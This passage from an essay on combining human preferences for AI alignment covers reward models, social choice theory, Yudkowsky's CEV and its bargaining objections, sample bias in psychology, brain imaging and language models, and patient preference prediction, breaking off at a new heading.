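They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The models had no information about which standard applied to which comparison. They then used *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

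| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Correct about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged near the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range roughly halved the failures of the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data, but slightly reduced accuracy. The same approach could protect a minority when a popular response would badly hurt them. However, the experiment mixed two standards of judgement, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

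Siththaranjan and his co-authors proved that a method that uses only data on which of two options people prefer cannot always recover the average strength of their preferences, however much data it has. The 100 people produce the same 51–49 split whether the minority prefers B by 10 units or by a tenth of a unit.

The 2026 survey describes several ways to get more information from raters. Researchers could ask each rater for two comparisons to see which opinions go together, or have raters choose the best of three options. They could also record how long people take to decide, which may indicate how strongly they feel. Each method works only under assumptions about how people choose.

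Another remedy is to train several reward models and keep the disagreement between them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a weighted set of reward models *pairwise calibrated* if its votes match those of the raters. If 70% of raters prefer one response to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. Writing $p$ for the raters' share and $\hat{p}$ for the models' share, the calibration error is the average of

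$$(\hat{p} - p)^2$$

over all pairs of responses. A single reward model has to come down on one side, so in this case its error is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can reduce the error to zero.

The researchers trained their models one at a time, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, combinations of two to four models beat the best score any single model could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. In one dataset, the "raters" were other AI models. Developers don't need to know who the raters were or divide them into groups in advance to use the method.

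The drawback of anonymous data is that the same percentages can come from infinitely many different populations. Suppose people split evenly over hunting and evenly over eating meat. The percentages don't show whether the same people oppose both. A reward model in the set might therefore rate eating meat as bad but hunting as good, a combination of views that hardly any real person holds. This would not matter much for writing a poem, but it would matter if an AI extrapolated what an imaginary person with those views would want after years of thought.

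A set of models is most useful when different people can have different outcomes. For example, a chatbot can offer several answers or let users choose the model they like best. Some decisions, such as whether to create conscious simulations, have a single outcome that everyone must live with, so somebody still has to combine the models.

### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

*Social choice theory* is the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, and its most famous result is discouraging. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He asked for four things:

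- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four. The Borda count breaks the third condition, since adding C changed the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair can leave the group with no favourite, even when each member's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

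An AI could respond by choosing at random. In their survey, Halpern and Micha recommend a *maximal lottery*, which sets the probabilities so that no single option or other lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. In this example, each option gets a one-in-three chance. An option that beats every other is certain to be chosen, so A would still win against B with 51 votes to 49.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Economist John Harsanyi reached a more constructive result in 1955 by assuming that people also have consistent preferences between gambles. These reveal how strongly a person feels about one outcome compared with another. If Ruth would give up a certain cup of coffee for a 50% chance of tea, with water otherwise, then going from water to coffee is worth less than half as much to her as going from water to tea. Harsanyi also assumed that the group's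 preferences between gambles are consistent, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

A commenter on the forum post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) said that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. That is reasonable, because an AI with detailed models of people should know more than how they rank the options. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on the probabilities, which is more plausible once an AI has worked out what everyone would want if they knew the same facts.

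One objection to the weighted sum is that it leaves out fairness. If two patients with equal claims need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. But both options get the same weighted sum, because one patient gets the kidney either way.

The theorem also doesn't specify the weights. Ruth's choices between gambles show how strong her preferences are relative to one another, but not relative to Fred's. Multiplying all her utilities by ten would represent the same choices but give her ten times as much influence, unless someone also divided her weight by ten. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how much each person's preferences count, which no record of choices can determine.

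### Looking for a common scale

The example of the 100 people assumed that a unit meant the same for everyone. Without that assumption, the AI needs a way to put people on the same scale.

It could set each person's favourite option at 1 and least favourite at 0. With only A and B on the list, each of the 51 then counts for as much as each of the 49, and A wins by 51 to 49. If the scale instead ran from a person's worst possible life to their best, most well-off students would place very little value on avoiding a paragraph about the Pell Grant, and the students who need the grant would place much more on seeing it. That seems closer to what people mean by caring a lot. But this scale still assumes that everyone's best and worst possible lives are equally far apart.

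Money is an even less reliable scale, because a rich man may pay $100 for something he hardly wants while a poor woman cannot offer that much for something she needs.

The economist Francis Edgeworth hoped that an instrument could solve this problem. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously record how much pleasure a person was feeling. He proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count as one unit, the same for everybody. But this would favour people who notice smaller differences. If Ruth can tell apart 100 steps between misery and bliss and Fred only 20, her happiness would count for five times as much as his, although their best and worst moments might feel much the same.

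Modern brain scanners do not measure pleasure directly. Blood vessels, age and even a cup of coffee can change the strength of an fMRI signal, so researchers usually compare each person's responses with their own baseline. A signal twice as strong in Ruth as in Fred may only mean that blood flow increases more readily in her brain.

Better scanners would remove some of these problems, but the brain may not use a fixed scale either. In 2009, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that monkey neurons that respond to the value of a drink adjust to the range of values on offer. The same response can therefore stand for a small reward in one session and a larger one in another. If human brains do this too, a strong signal might mean only that an option is good compared with the others in the experiment.

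Lionel Robbins, another economist, raised a more basic objection in the 1930s, arguing that no observation could show whether one person got more satisfaction than another. Even identical brain activity in two people would not prove that they felt the same, unless one assumed that similar brains have similar feelings.

That is a sensible assumption, and Robbins's objection can be taken too far. Nobody seriously doubts that a man with a broken leg is in more pain than a woman with a stubbed toe. Human brains are similar enough that scans might eventually improve on such everyday judgements, particularly about pain. Scans would help less with wants that involve little feeling. A father may care more about his children's future after his death than about any pleasure he will ever have, yet thinking about that future may not produce a strong signal in his brain.

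### How CEV weighs a minority against a majority

CEV was meant to weigh how strongly and clearly people hold their preferences, rather than simply follow the majority. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky says that a "minor, muddled preference" held by 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%. He uses *coherence* to mean strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions. It increases as more people agree, and as they support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases when others actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less.

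He gives no formula. For example, suppose an AI multiplies the share of people who hold a view by how strong and how clear it is. If the 60% have a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.5, they score 0.3. If the 10% have a strength of 10 and a clarity of 1, they score 1 and outweigh the majority. That result depends mainly on the strength of 10, which requires the common scale that nobody has. Emotion and settled philosophy may also give different answers about whose preference is stronger. Either a calm man with a lifelong conviction or a woman in a rage could be said to have the stronger preference.

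The number of people who have to agree depends on what the AI would do. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create. Ruling out a few narrow possibilities takes less consensus than steering humanity towards one particular future. Where people's future views depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open.

Arbital applies the rule to animals. In a world with superintelligent AI, most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposes hurting them should be able to prevent it. Supporters of animal rights would then have no reason to try to seize control of the AI. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, Arbital suggests bringing something both would like. Failing that, you could look for a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide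 whose taste wins.

This caution works best when doing nothing is acceptable. Suppose A would allow people to create conscious simulations and B would ban them. Neither the 51 people nor the 49 are close to a consensus, so the AI might not act. If people can already create simulations, inaction has the same effect as choosing A, even though B has a much higher total.

### Bargaining when some people want to do harm

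People can sometimes reach a fair result without a common scale if they can trade. The 49 could offer to support the majority on several other questions in return for B, and the 51 might agree because they hardly care about A. In 2009 Nick Bostrom suggested a similar "parliamentary model" for weighing rival moral theories. Delegates for each theory bargain over a decision, and can spend most of their influence on the issues that matter most to them. Arbital's page on CEV refers to this model, with delegates representing people's extrapolated volitions.

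Bargainers need to know what will happen if they fail to agree, which economists call the *baseline*. In Bostrom's model, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, so a group with 1% of the delegates has a 1% chance of getting what it wants. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The imaginary lottery is meant to protect minorities, because otherwise even a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

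Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) argues that this baseline gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal. Because all the delegates must act as if a lottery will decide, everyone else faces a small chance of an almost unlimited punishment. The fanatics' delegates offer to accept a lesser punishment if the others vote for it. The others agree because they prefer the certainty of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, provided the AI can think of something far worse.

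Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023. In his example, 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Let Heaven be worth 1, Hell −100, and nothing at all 0. If the fanatics are a share $q$ of the population and Hell is worth $-H$, an ordinary person expects the lottery to be worth

$$(1-q) - qH.$$

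With $q = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, this comes to −0.01, so ordinary people would do slightly better to let the fanatics have the entire future if the fanatics agreed to do no harm. The lottery is worse for ordinary people than getting nothing once $q$ exceeds $1/(1+H)$. If Hell were a billion times as bad as Heaven is good, nine fanatics among eight billion people would be enough to make it worse.

Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start from such a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it.

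The objection does not apply in the same way to the 2004 rule, under which strong opposition from the other 99% would stop the fanatics' plan. A generic human model would also give little weight to the fanatics, but for the same reason it would give little weight to the students who need the Pell Grant.

Cederborg's own remedy is to limit which preferences count. The AI would consider a preference about a man called Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of including it. This would remove the fanatics' threat, but somebody has to decide which preferences are about Steve and which express concern for him. If Steve plays the drums, his neighbour's wish for a quiet night is partly about him. A fanatic might also sincerely believe that torture would save Steve's soul.

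Cederborg concludes more broadly that launching any AI that does what a group wants would be a mistake, because billions of other people would decide which preferences the AI adopts about an individual like Steve. This conclusion seems too strong for designs that make it easy to block harm, but those designs need a separate account of what counts as harm.

Another option is to change the baseline so that the world stays as it is if the delegates fail to agree. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone with the lottery. But people who are starving or in prison would bargain from a much worse position than those who are already comfortable, and might have to settle for very little.

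## Narrow samples and the defaults they set

Any rule for combining people's wishes needs an estimate of what each person wants, and an AI would have little or no data about many of them. It would have to assume that they resemble the people it has measured. This default is easy to apply and probably accurate for needs that nearly everyone has. But researchers have mostly measured people in rich Western countries, and models built on that data often make larger errors about others, including some that look a lot like stereotypes.

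### How a sample becomes a default

Suppose an AI has to predict how often Ruth will follow her own plans when her parents object. People in its sample do so 80% of the time on average. The AI has seen Ruth face this choice five times, and she followed her own plans once. A standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence is

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{nx + km}{n + k},$$

where $m$ is the sample's average, $x$ is Ruth's own average over $n$ observations, and $k$ is the number of observations that the sample's average counts for. With $m = 0.8$, $k = 20$, $x = 0.2$ and $n = 5$, the estimate is 0.68. The AI therefore expects Ruth to defy her parents most of the time, although she has done so once in five. If she goes on behaving this way, it will need more than 20 observations before its estimate falls below 0.5. If it had never observed her, its estimate would be 0.8.

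The value of $k$ also comes from the sample. In the usual model for yes-or-no choices, if people's individual averages have a standard deviation of $s$, then

$$k = \frac{m(1-m)}{s^2} - 1.$$

A $k$ of 20 means that people in the sample differ by only about 9 percentage points. If they differed by 20 points, $k$ would be 3, and the estimate for Ruth after five observations would be 0.425. A narrow sample's average may be wrong for people outside it, and because the sample's members are so alike, the AI also needs more observations to move away from that average.

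The default helps a lot for people who resemble the sample. After five observations, an estimate based only on a person's own choices is typically off by 17 percentage points, and blending in the sample's average reduces the error to 8. For Ruth, blending increases the typical error from 18 points to 48. The average squared error across the population still falls if fewer than about 11% of people are like Ruth. In that case, a team that checked only overall accuracy would approve the default even though it makes estimates for people like her much worse.

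Language models behave in a similar way, though they don't contain an explicit $m$ or $k$. When a prompt gives little information about a person, the model defaults to whatever was common in its training data.

### Who takes part in psychology experiments

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reviewed how well psychology's usual participants represent humanity. They cited a survey of leading journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which had 12% of the world's population. Many were American undergraduates. They called these people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and found them often unusual compared with everyone else.

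One of its examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Americans usually offer close to half and often refuse low offers. Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter on average and almost never refused. An AI that took Americans as its default would wrongly predict that a Machiguenga farmer would resent a low offer he would be glad to take.

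The review also described similarities between people in very different societies, and people can play a game differently without differing deeply in their values. But psychologists cannot tell which of their findings apply to everyone if they test only one kind of person. Centaur's training data come from experiments like these and have the same problem.

### Who gets scanned

Brain imaging samples are narrow partly because scanning is expensive. An MRI scan costs $500 to $1,000 an hour, and many researchers, particularly in poorer countries, have no scanner, according to *Increasing the representation of minoritized youth for inclusive and reproducible brain-behavior associations* (Ramduny, Uddin and colleagues, 2024). At those rates, a one-hour scan of every living person would cost $4 trillion to $8 trillion.

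*Neuroimaging data repositories and AI-driven healthcare* reports that the large public collections of brain scans come mainly from North America and Europe because rich countries have the money and legal systems to support them. About 95% of participants in UK Biobank are white, as are about 76% of those in the Human Connectome Project, a widely used American collection. About 59% of Americans were white and not Hispanic in 2021. Collections for particular diseases can be narrower still. In one large American study of Alzheimer's disease, 92% of dementia patients were white, according to *Understanding ethnic diversity in open dementia neuroimaging data sets*.

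Researchers then often exclude people who moved too much during the scan, because head movement creates false patterns in fMRI data. Ramduny and colleagues applied a common movement cutoff to scans of 5,733 American children aged 9 and 10.

| Group | Children scanned | Kept after the cutoff | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,676 | 2,266 | 62% |
| Black | 810 | 410 | 51% |
| Hispanic | 1,247 | 666 | 53% |

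This collection was designed to reflect the population of the United States, and the cutoff made it less representative. Much of the loss was avoidable. When Ramduny and colleagues instead kept each child's 100 steadiest moments of scanning, they excluded only one of 5,733 children and found similar links between brain activity and behaviour.

Other groups are left out for similar reasons. Movement cutoffs tend to exclude younger autistic children and those with stronger autistic traits, according to *Pregistered movie-fMRI analyses reveal altered visual feature encoding in autism in pSTS*. Some laboratories that measure brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp turn away people with thick or coarse hair, a practice that *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS* urges researchers to report. But in *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences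 in Neural Reactivity to Stress*, Black volunteers were more likely than white ones to take part in the scanning, and the researchers found no racial difference in whose data they discarded.

A sample that corrects one bias can still be narrow. Existing charts of brain growth relied mostly on Western data, so *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories* used scans of 43,037 people from 29 Chinese provinces. Among participants who stated their ethnicity, 98.5% were Han, compared with about 91% of China's population.

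### Brain models that learn a stereotype

An unrepresentative sample would do little harm if the same relationship between brain and behaviour held for everyone. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested this by examining the people its models got wrong. The researchers measured how strongly activity in different brain regions rose and fell together, and trained classifiers to tell from this whether a person had scored high or low on tests of memory, vocabulary and other skills. They started with 129 people scanned at Yale and repeated the work on two other datasets of 163 and 664 people.

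With the most informative scan for each test, the classifiers were right 68% of the time on average. They were consistently right about most people and consistently wrong about a smaller group. If the mistakes had been random, most people would have been misclassified in roughly half of the repeated runs. Classifiers trained on one collection did worse than chance on the people misclassified by classifiers trained on another. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had selected these people for being misclassified and the classifiers resembled one another.

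In the Yale sample, high scorers tended to have more education, and the classifiers often misclassified people with high scores and little education, or low scores and a lot of it. They also tended to classify high scorers who were not white as low scorers, and white low scorers as high scorers, although they had been given no information about race. The classifiers had learned to recognize the typical background of the sample's high scorers as well as the skill itself.

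As far as Greene and colleagues could tell, the misclassified people did not have differently organized brains. When the researchers reversed the direction of the brain signals in a classifier that worked for the majority, it classified these people correctly 64% of the time in one comparison and 76% in another. A connection that went with high scores in one group went with low scores in the other.

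*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) compared prediction errors for African Americans and white Americans. The researchers trained models on 948 adults and, separately, on 5,351 children, with white Americans the largest group in both sets. They then tested the models on pairs of one African American and one white American with similar scores, ages and head movement. Among adults, the models predicted six measures reasonably well, and their errors were larger for African Americans on five of them. Among children, the models predicted ten measures reasonably well, and their errors were larger for African Americans on four and for white Americans on one.

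Across the children's measures, the models tended to underestimate African American children's cognitive test scores, compared with those of matched white children, and to overestimate problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. An AI with a similar bias about values might judge a child to be more hostile than she is and discount her wishes.

These two studies used some of the same scans, so they are not fully independent. They also predicted test scores, personality and behaviour problems, not what people want. Forecasts of film and video choices from brain activity have generalised better to crowds unlike the volunteers, though only among online workers. Brain signals for simple attraction may therefore transfer between groups more easily than signals for complicated traits. What a person would want on reflection seems closer to a complicated trait.

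### Whose answers language models give

Language models learn from far more people than any laboratory could test, but those people are not a random sample either. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The groups whose views the models matched worst included people over 65 and widowed people. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to a survey of values with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled ChatGPT's (a correlation of −0.70).

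Those models are long out of date. A larger study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 newer models. The models' responses varied much less than people's preferences did, so choosing between models would have helped a user little in finding one closer to her own preferences.

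Measurements of this kind are less reliable than a single correlation suggests. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) discusses work by Khan and colleagues that tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural alignment: that a model's answers stay the same when only the format of the question changes, that its agreement with a culture on some topics predicts its agreement on others, and that a prompt can make it answer reliably from a particular culture's point of view. They found that none of the three held. A chart that places a model near Sweden and far from Jordan may therefore partly reflect how the researchers laid out the questions. This is as much a reason to doubt claims that a model represents a culture well as claims that it doesn't.

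### Describing a person by her group

One remedy is to tell the AI more about the person. It can then replace the sample's average $m$ with an average for people of Ruth's country, age and religion. Tao and colleagues reported in 2024 that asking some versions of GPT-4 to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results in 71% to 81% of countries. In the others, it didn't help or widened the gap.

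The group average is useful only if it comes from the group's own members. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that text on the internet rarely states who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" mostly appears in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore imitate what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

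To test this, Wang and colleagues collected answers from 3,200 Americans. Some answered as members of a group, and others imitated members of a group they did not belong to. The researchers then asked four language models to answer as members of the same groups, and used six measures of similarity to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers. This gave 24 comparisons for each group on a question about what it is like to belong to it. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. The researchers suggest that white people seldom mention their own race, so text that does mention it often comes from others.

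The mistakes could be crude. When prompted for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 wrote that its perspective was "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A real blind voter is more likely to talk about immigration itself than about being blind.

The effect depended on the task, and it nearly disappeared when people and models judged whether a message was offensive. All four models date from 2023, so the exact numbers don't apply to current ones, but the cause would remain in any model that learns mainly from text without information about who wrote it.

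Wang and colleagues also found that models *flatten* groups: their answers vary less than those of the group's real members, much as digital twins' answers do. They attribute this to a training objective that rewards likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model scores best on that objective when its probabilities match how often people give each answer, including rare ones.

Some changes to the prompt reduced these problems without removing them. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre often produced answers closer to those of real Black men than using the label "Black man" did, presumably because people's names appear next to what they write. But this works only for groups that a name can suggest, so it doesn't work for blind or non-binary people. Describing someone by her politics or behaviour avoids treating race or sex as the explanation for her views, but it requires knowing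 her politics or behaviour first.

### Reweighting and collecting more data

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups that are too small in it. If half of a country's people live in villages but only 100 of 1,000 respondents do, each villager counts for 5 and each town-dweller for about 0.56. The average then has the right balance, but it depends heavily on 100 people. With weights $w_i$, the sample is worth about as much as an unweighted one of size

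$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

which here is 360.

Weighting cannot make up for villagers if the sample contains none. If the only villagers in the sample have smartphones, weighting will make them stand in for villagers without smartphones. Pollsters can weight only by characteristics they have recorded, and they may not have thought to ask about the one that matters.

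Balancing the data doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained brain models only on African Americans, predictions for African Americans improved but remained less accurate than those for white Americans. The tests themselves may be part of the problem. Greene and colleagues give the example that native English speakers who can silently repeat digits faster remember longer lists of them, while this link is much weaker among native Mandarin speakers, who also do better overall. The same score can therefore come from different mental processes, and a statistical correction that assumes one relationship for everybody can introduce new errors. Greene and colleagues recommend collecting more background information and, where necessary, building separate models for different groups.

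Broader data help most if the AI also learns how much people differ. Suppose half the world behaves like the original sample, with an average of 0.8, and half behaves like Ruth, with an average of 0.2. A balanced sample would have a mean of 0.5, which matches neither group. But the standard deviation would now be 30 percentage points, so $k$ would be only about 1.8. After five observations, the estimate for Ruth would be 0.28, much closer to her true average of 0.2 than the original estimate of 0.68.

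Collecting such data is slow and costly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses, and linked each person's ratings to a profile of their background and views. That averages 20 people per country, but unlike most text on the internet, these data show who said what. In their 2025 study, Zhang, Milli and colleagues produced a larger successor with almost 200,000 comparisons, from fewer countries but in several languages.

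Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that recruiting more people would not solve. Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown, and these may be nearly the same if a language model wrote them all. Suppose a woman would prefer advice that puts family duty first, but all four responses tell her to follow her own goals. Her choice will show only which of the four she dislikes least. Researchers therefore have to make the responses differ on purpose.

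Online studies also miss people who are offline, an estimated 2.2 billion in 2025 according to the International Telecommunication Union. Researchers can visit them, but Li warns that methods based on participation burden communities with working out and explaining their values. Communities with better institutions for doing so may end up with more influence. Still, such work can find things that developers miss. Li describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own.

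### When a generic default is good enough

For some people, the only alternative to a default is to leave them out. If an AI has no data about a woman in a remote village, assuming that she wants clean water and children who survive is much better than treating her as if she wanted nothing. A generic model also requires almost no resources per person and doesn't require the AI to watch her or scan her brain.

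Much of human motivation may also be common to everyone. Yudkowsky argues that people rely on a shared emotional psychology so constantly that they don't notice it. He thinks human minds contain hundreds of drives, and that any short list of principles a programmer wrote would omit most of them. Even a model fitted to American students would probably include many drives the programmer forgot, such as curiosity, embarrassment and affection for children.

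This argument supports some defaults much more than others. Nearly everyone tries to avoid starving, both in Denmark and among the Machiguenga, so the average is high and people differ little, which justifies a large $k$. People in different societies disagree much more about how far to obey their parents, so $k$ should be small, and the AI should ask or wait before acting on the default. The AI could set $k$ separately for each question, but only after measuring people in many kinds of society, because a narrow sample makes people look alike on almost everything.

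A generic default may be good enough for the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky wanted from CEV, although he warned that the result need not match any individual's best decision. The default is much less suitable if the AI goes on to settle questions about religion, family or how to die.

### Who counts before there are any data

Someone has to decide whose wishes the AI should estimate. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, draws on Seth Baum's argument that designers cannot leave three choices to the AI: whose views or interests it includes (which Baum calls *standing*), how it identifies them, and how it combines them. The AI cannot settle standing by asking humanity, because someone must first decide who belongs to the group it asks.

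CEV gives standing to everyone alive. Yudkowsky defends this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are building a powerful AI and sincerely worry about getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world, so the programmers should do the same. Yudkowsky also dislikes giving more weight to wise or kind people, because programmers who define wisdom themselves would be taking over the world by proxy.

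Including everyone alive still leaves hard cases. For an infant, the AI has only a default, and her own mind may not help much. Yudkowsky points out that the idea that babies should grow into human adults comes from their genes and their parents, and isn't in a six-month-old's mind. An AI that extrapolated only her present wishes might turn her into something no parent would recognize. He expects most people to want to prevent this, but admits that a later civilization might see their interference as wronging the child. A man with Alzheimer's disease has left a long record of choices, but the AI would have to decide whether his earlier self may speak for him now.

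Future people have left no data, and what the AI does will affect which of them exist. Yudkowsky thinks there could be trillions or more, but he bases CEV on the people alive today. He argues that some key decisions rightly belong to the living, as long as later generations can reconsider. Future people's interests therefore count only as far as living people would care about them.

Moret objects to the same arrangement for animals and possible digital minds. He compares CEV with two hypothetical versions that extrapolate the volition of only the AI company's head or only men. Nobody would accept a plan that relied on men coming to treat women's interests as equal to their own, even though men might do so after enough reflection. Under CEV, animals would have to rely on humans in the same way, and Moret argues that humans' record of factory farming makes this riskier. He proposes including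 all sentient beings directly, though he accepts that practical difficulties could outweigh his reasons for this.

The comparison is a good argument against leaving animals out, but it doesn't show how to include them. Researchers can ask a woman what she wants and predict how she would think with more information. A hen that knew more and thought faster would hardly be a hen, so the AI would need a human theory of what is good for hens. Yudkowsky would let the first extrapolation of humanity decide whether chimpanzees should count in the next one. That avoids writing a theory of animal interests into the first version, but it leaves the decision to humans, who keep animals in cages.

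### Picking the human to start from

If CEV failed, the programmers could start again from an idealized generic human or another starting point on Yudkowsky's list. Each would probably give a different answer, so choosing among them is a way of choosing the answer. Yudkowsky calls it gerrymandering to go through acceptable designs in search of one that suits the programmers especially well. He would allow them about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and choosing freely among $N$ designs gives

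$$\log_2 N \text{ bits},$$

so three designs give about 1.6 bits and sixteen give 4. He thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen.

Choosing among even a few designs can make a large difference to the result. Suppose the programmers rate each design's outcome from 0 to 1 by their own tastes, and every rating is equally likely. A single design will score 0.5 on average, the best of three 0.75, and the best of sixteen 0.94. Counting the designs also leaves out the influence the programmers had when they wrote the list, such as choosing to include a human with a push toward altruism and leave out one with a push toward piety.

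Yudkowsky would let the system try a few reasonable definitions of what humanity wants until one gave a coherent answer, provided that the search was small and coherence was the only test. The programmers' opinion of the answer would not affect which definition was chosen.

Ordinary decisions about data can have the same effect as choosing an idealized human. A team might try two samples, two ways of weighting them and two values of $k$, look at what humanity supposedly wants in each case, and keep the version that seems most sensible. It would then have chosen among eight designs and used 3 bits of influence, probably while believing it was only cleaning up the data. It could avoid this by fixing the sample, the weights and $k$ in writing before anyone sees a result.

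## Deciding for people by predicting them

The last step is for the AI to act on its prediction without asking the people concerned. Doctors and relatives already have to do this for patients who cannot speak for themselves, and researchers have built systems in which models of people vote on their behalf. In recent tests, models have been wrong about patients' wishes roughly three times in ten, about as often as relatives usually are. Even with better accuracy, predicting what people would choose is not the same as getting their permission, and an AI rewarded for satisfying people's preferences may change those preferences instead.

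### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard *substituted judgment*. It requires a fairly small extrapolation, from the person the relative knew to the same person facing a medical decision.

Researchers use hypothetical cases to test how well relatives predict a patient's choices. They might ask a healthy man whether he would want doctors to restart his heart if he were in a coma after a stroke, and separately ask his wife to predict his answer. A 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people. The relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes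 beforehand.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates' predictions with those of a generic rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because many of the harder scenarios lacked the necessary data.

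Two equally accurate methods can be wrong about different people. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts this preference for every patient is wrong about everyone who doesn't share it. A relative may make more mistakes about typical patients but has at least some chance of knowing that a particular patient is unusual.

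In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose.

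*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) describes the first version to use machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and a third used richer data about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. This is good evidence that a model can compete with a relative on this decision. How much the model has learned depends on how evenly people divide, because if 65% of a group want resuscitation, a program that always answers yes will be right 65% of the time.

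### When a prediction is good enough to act on

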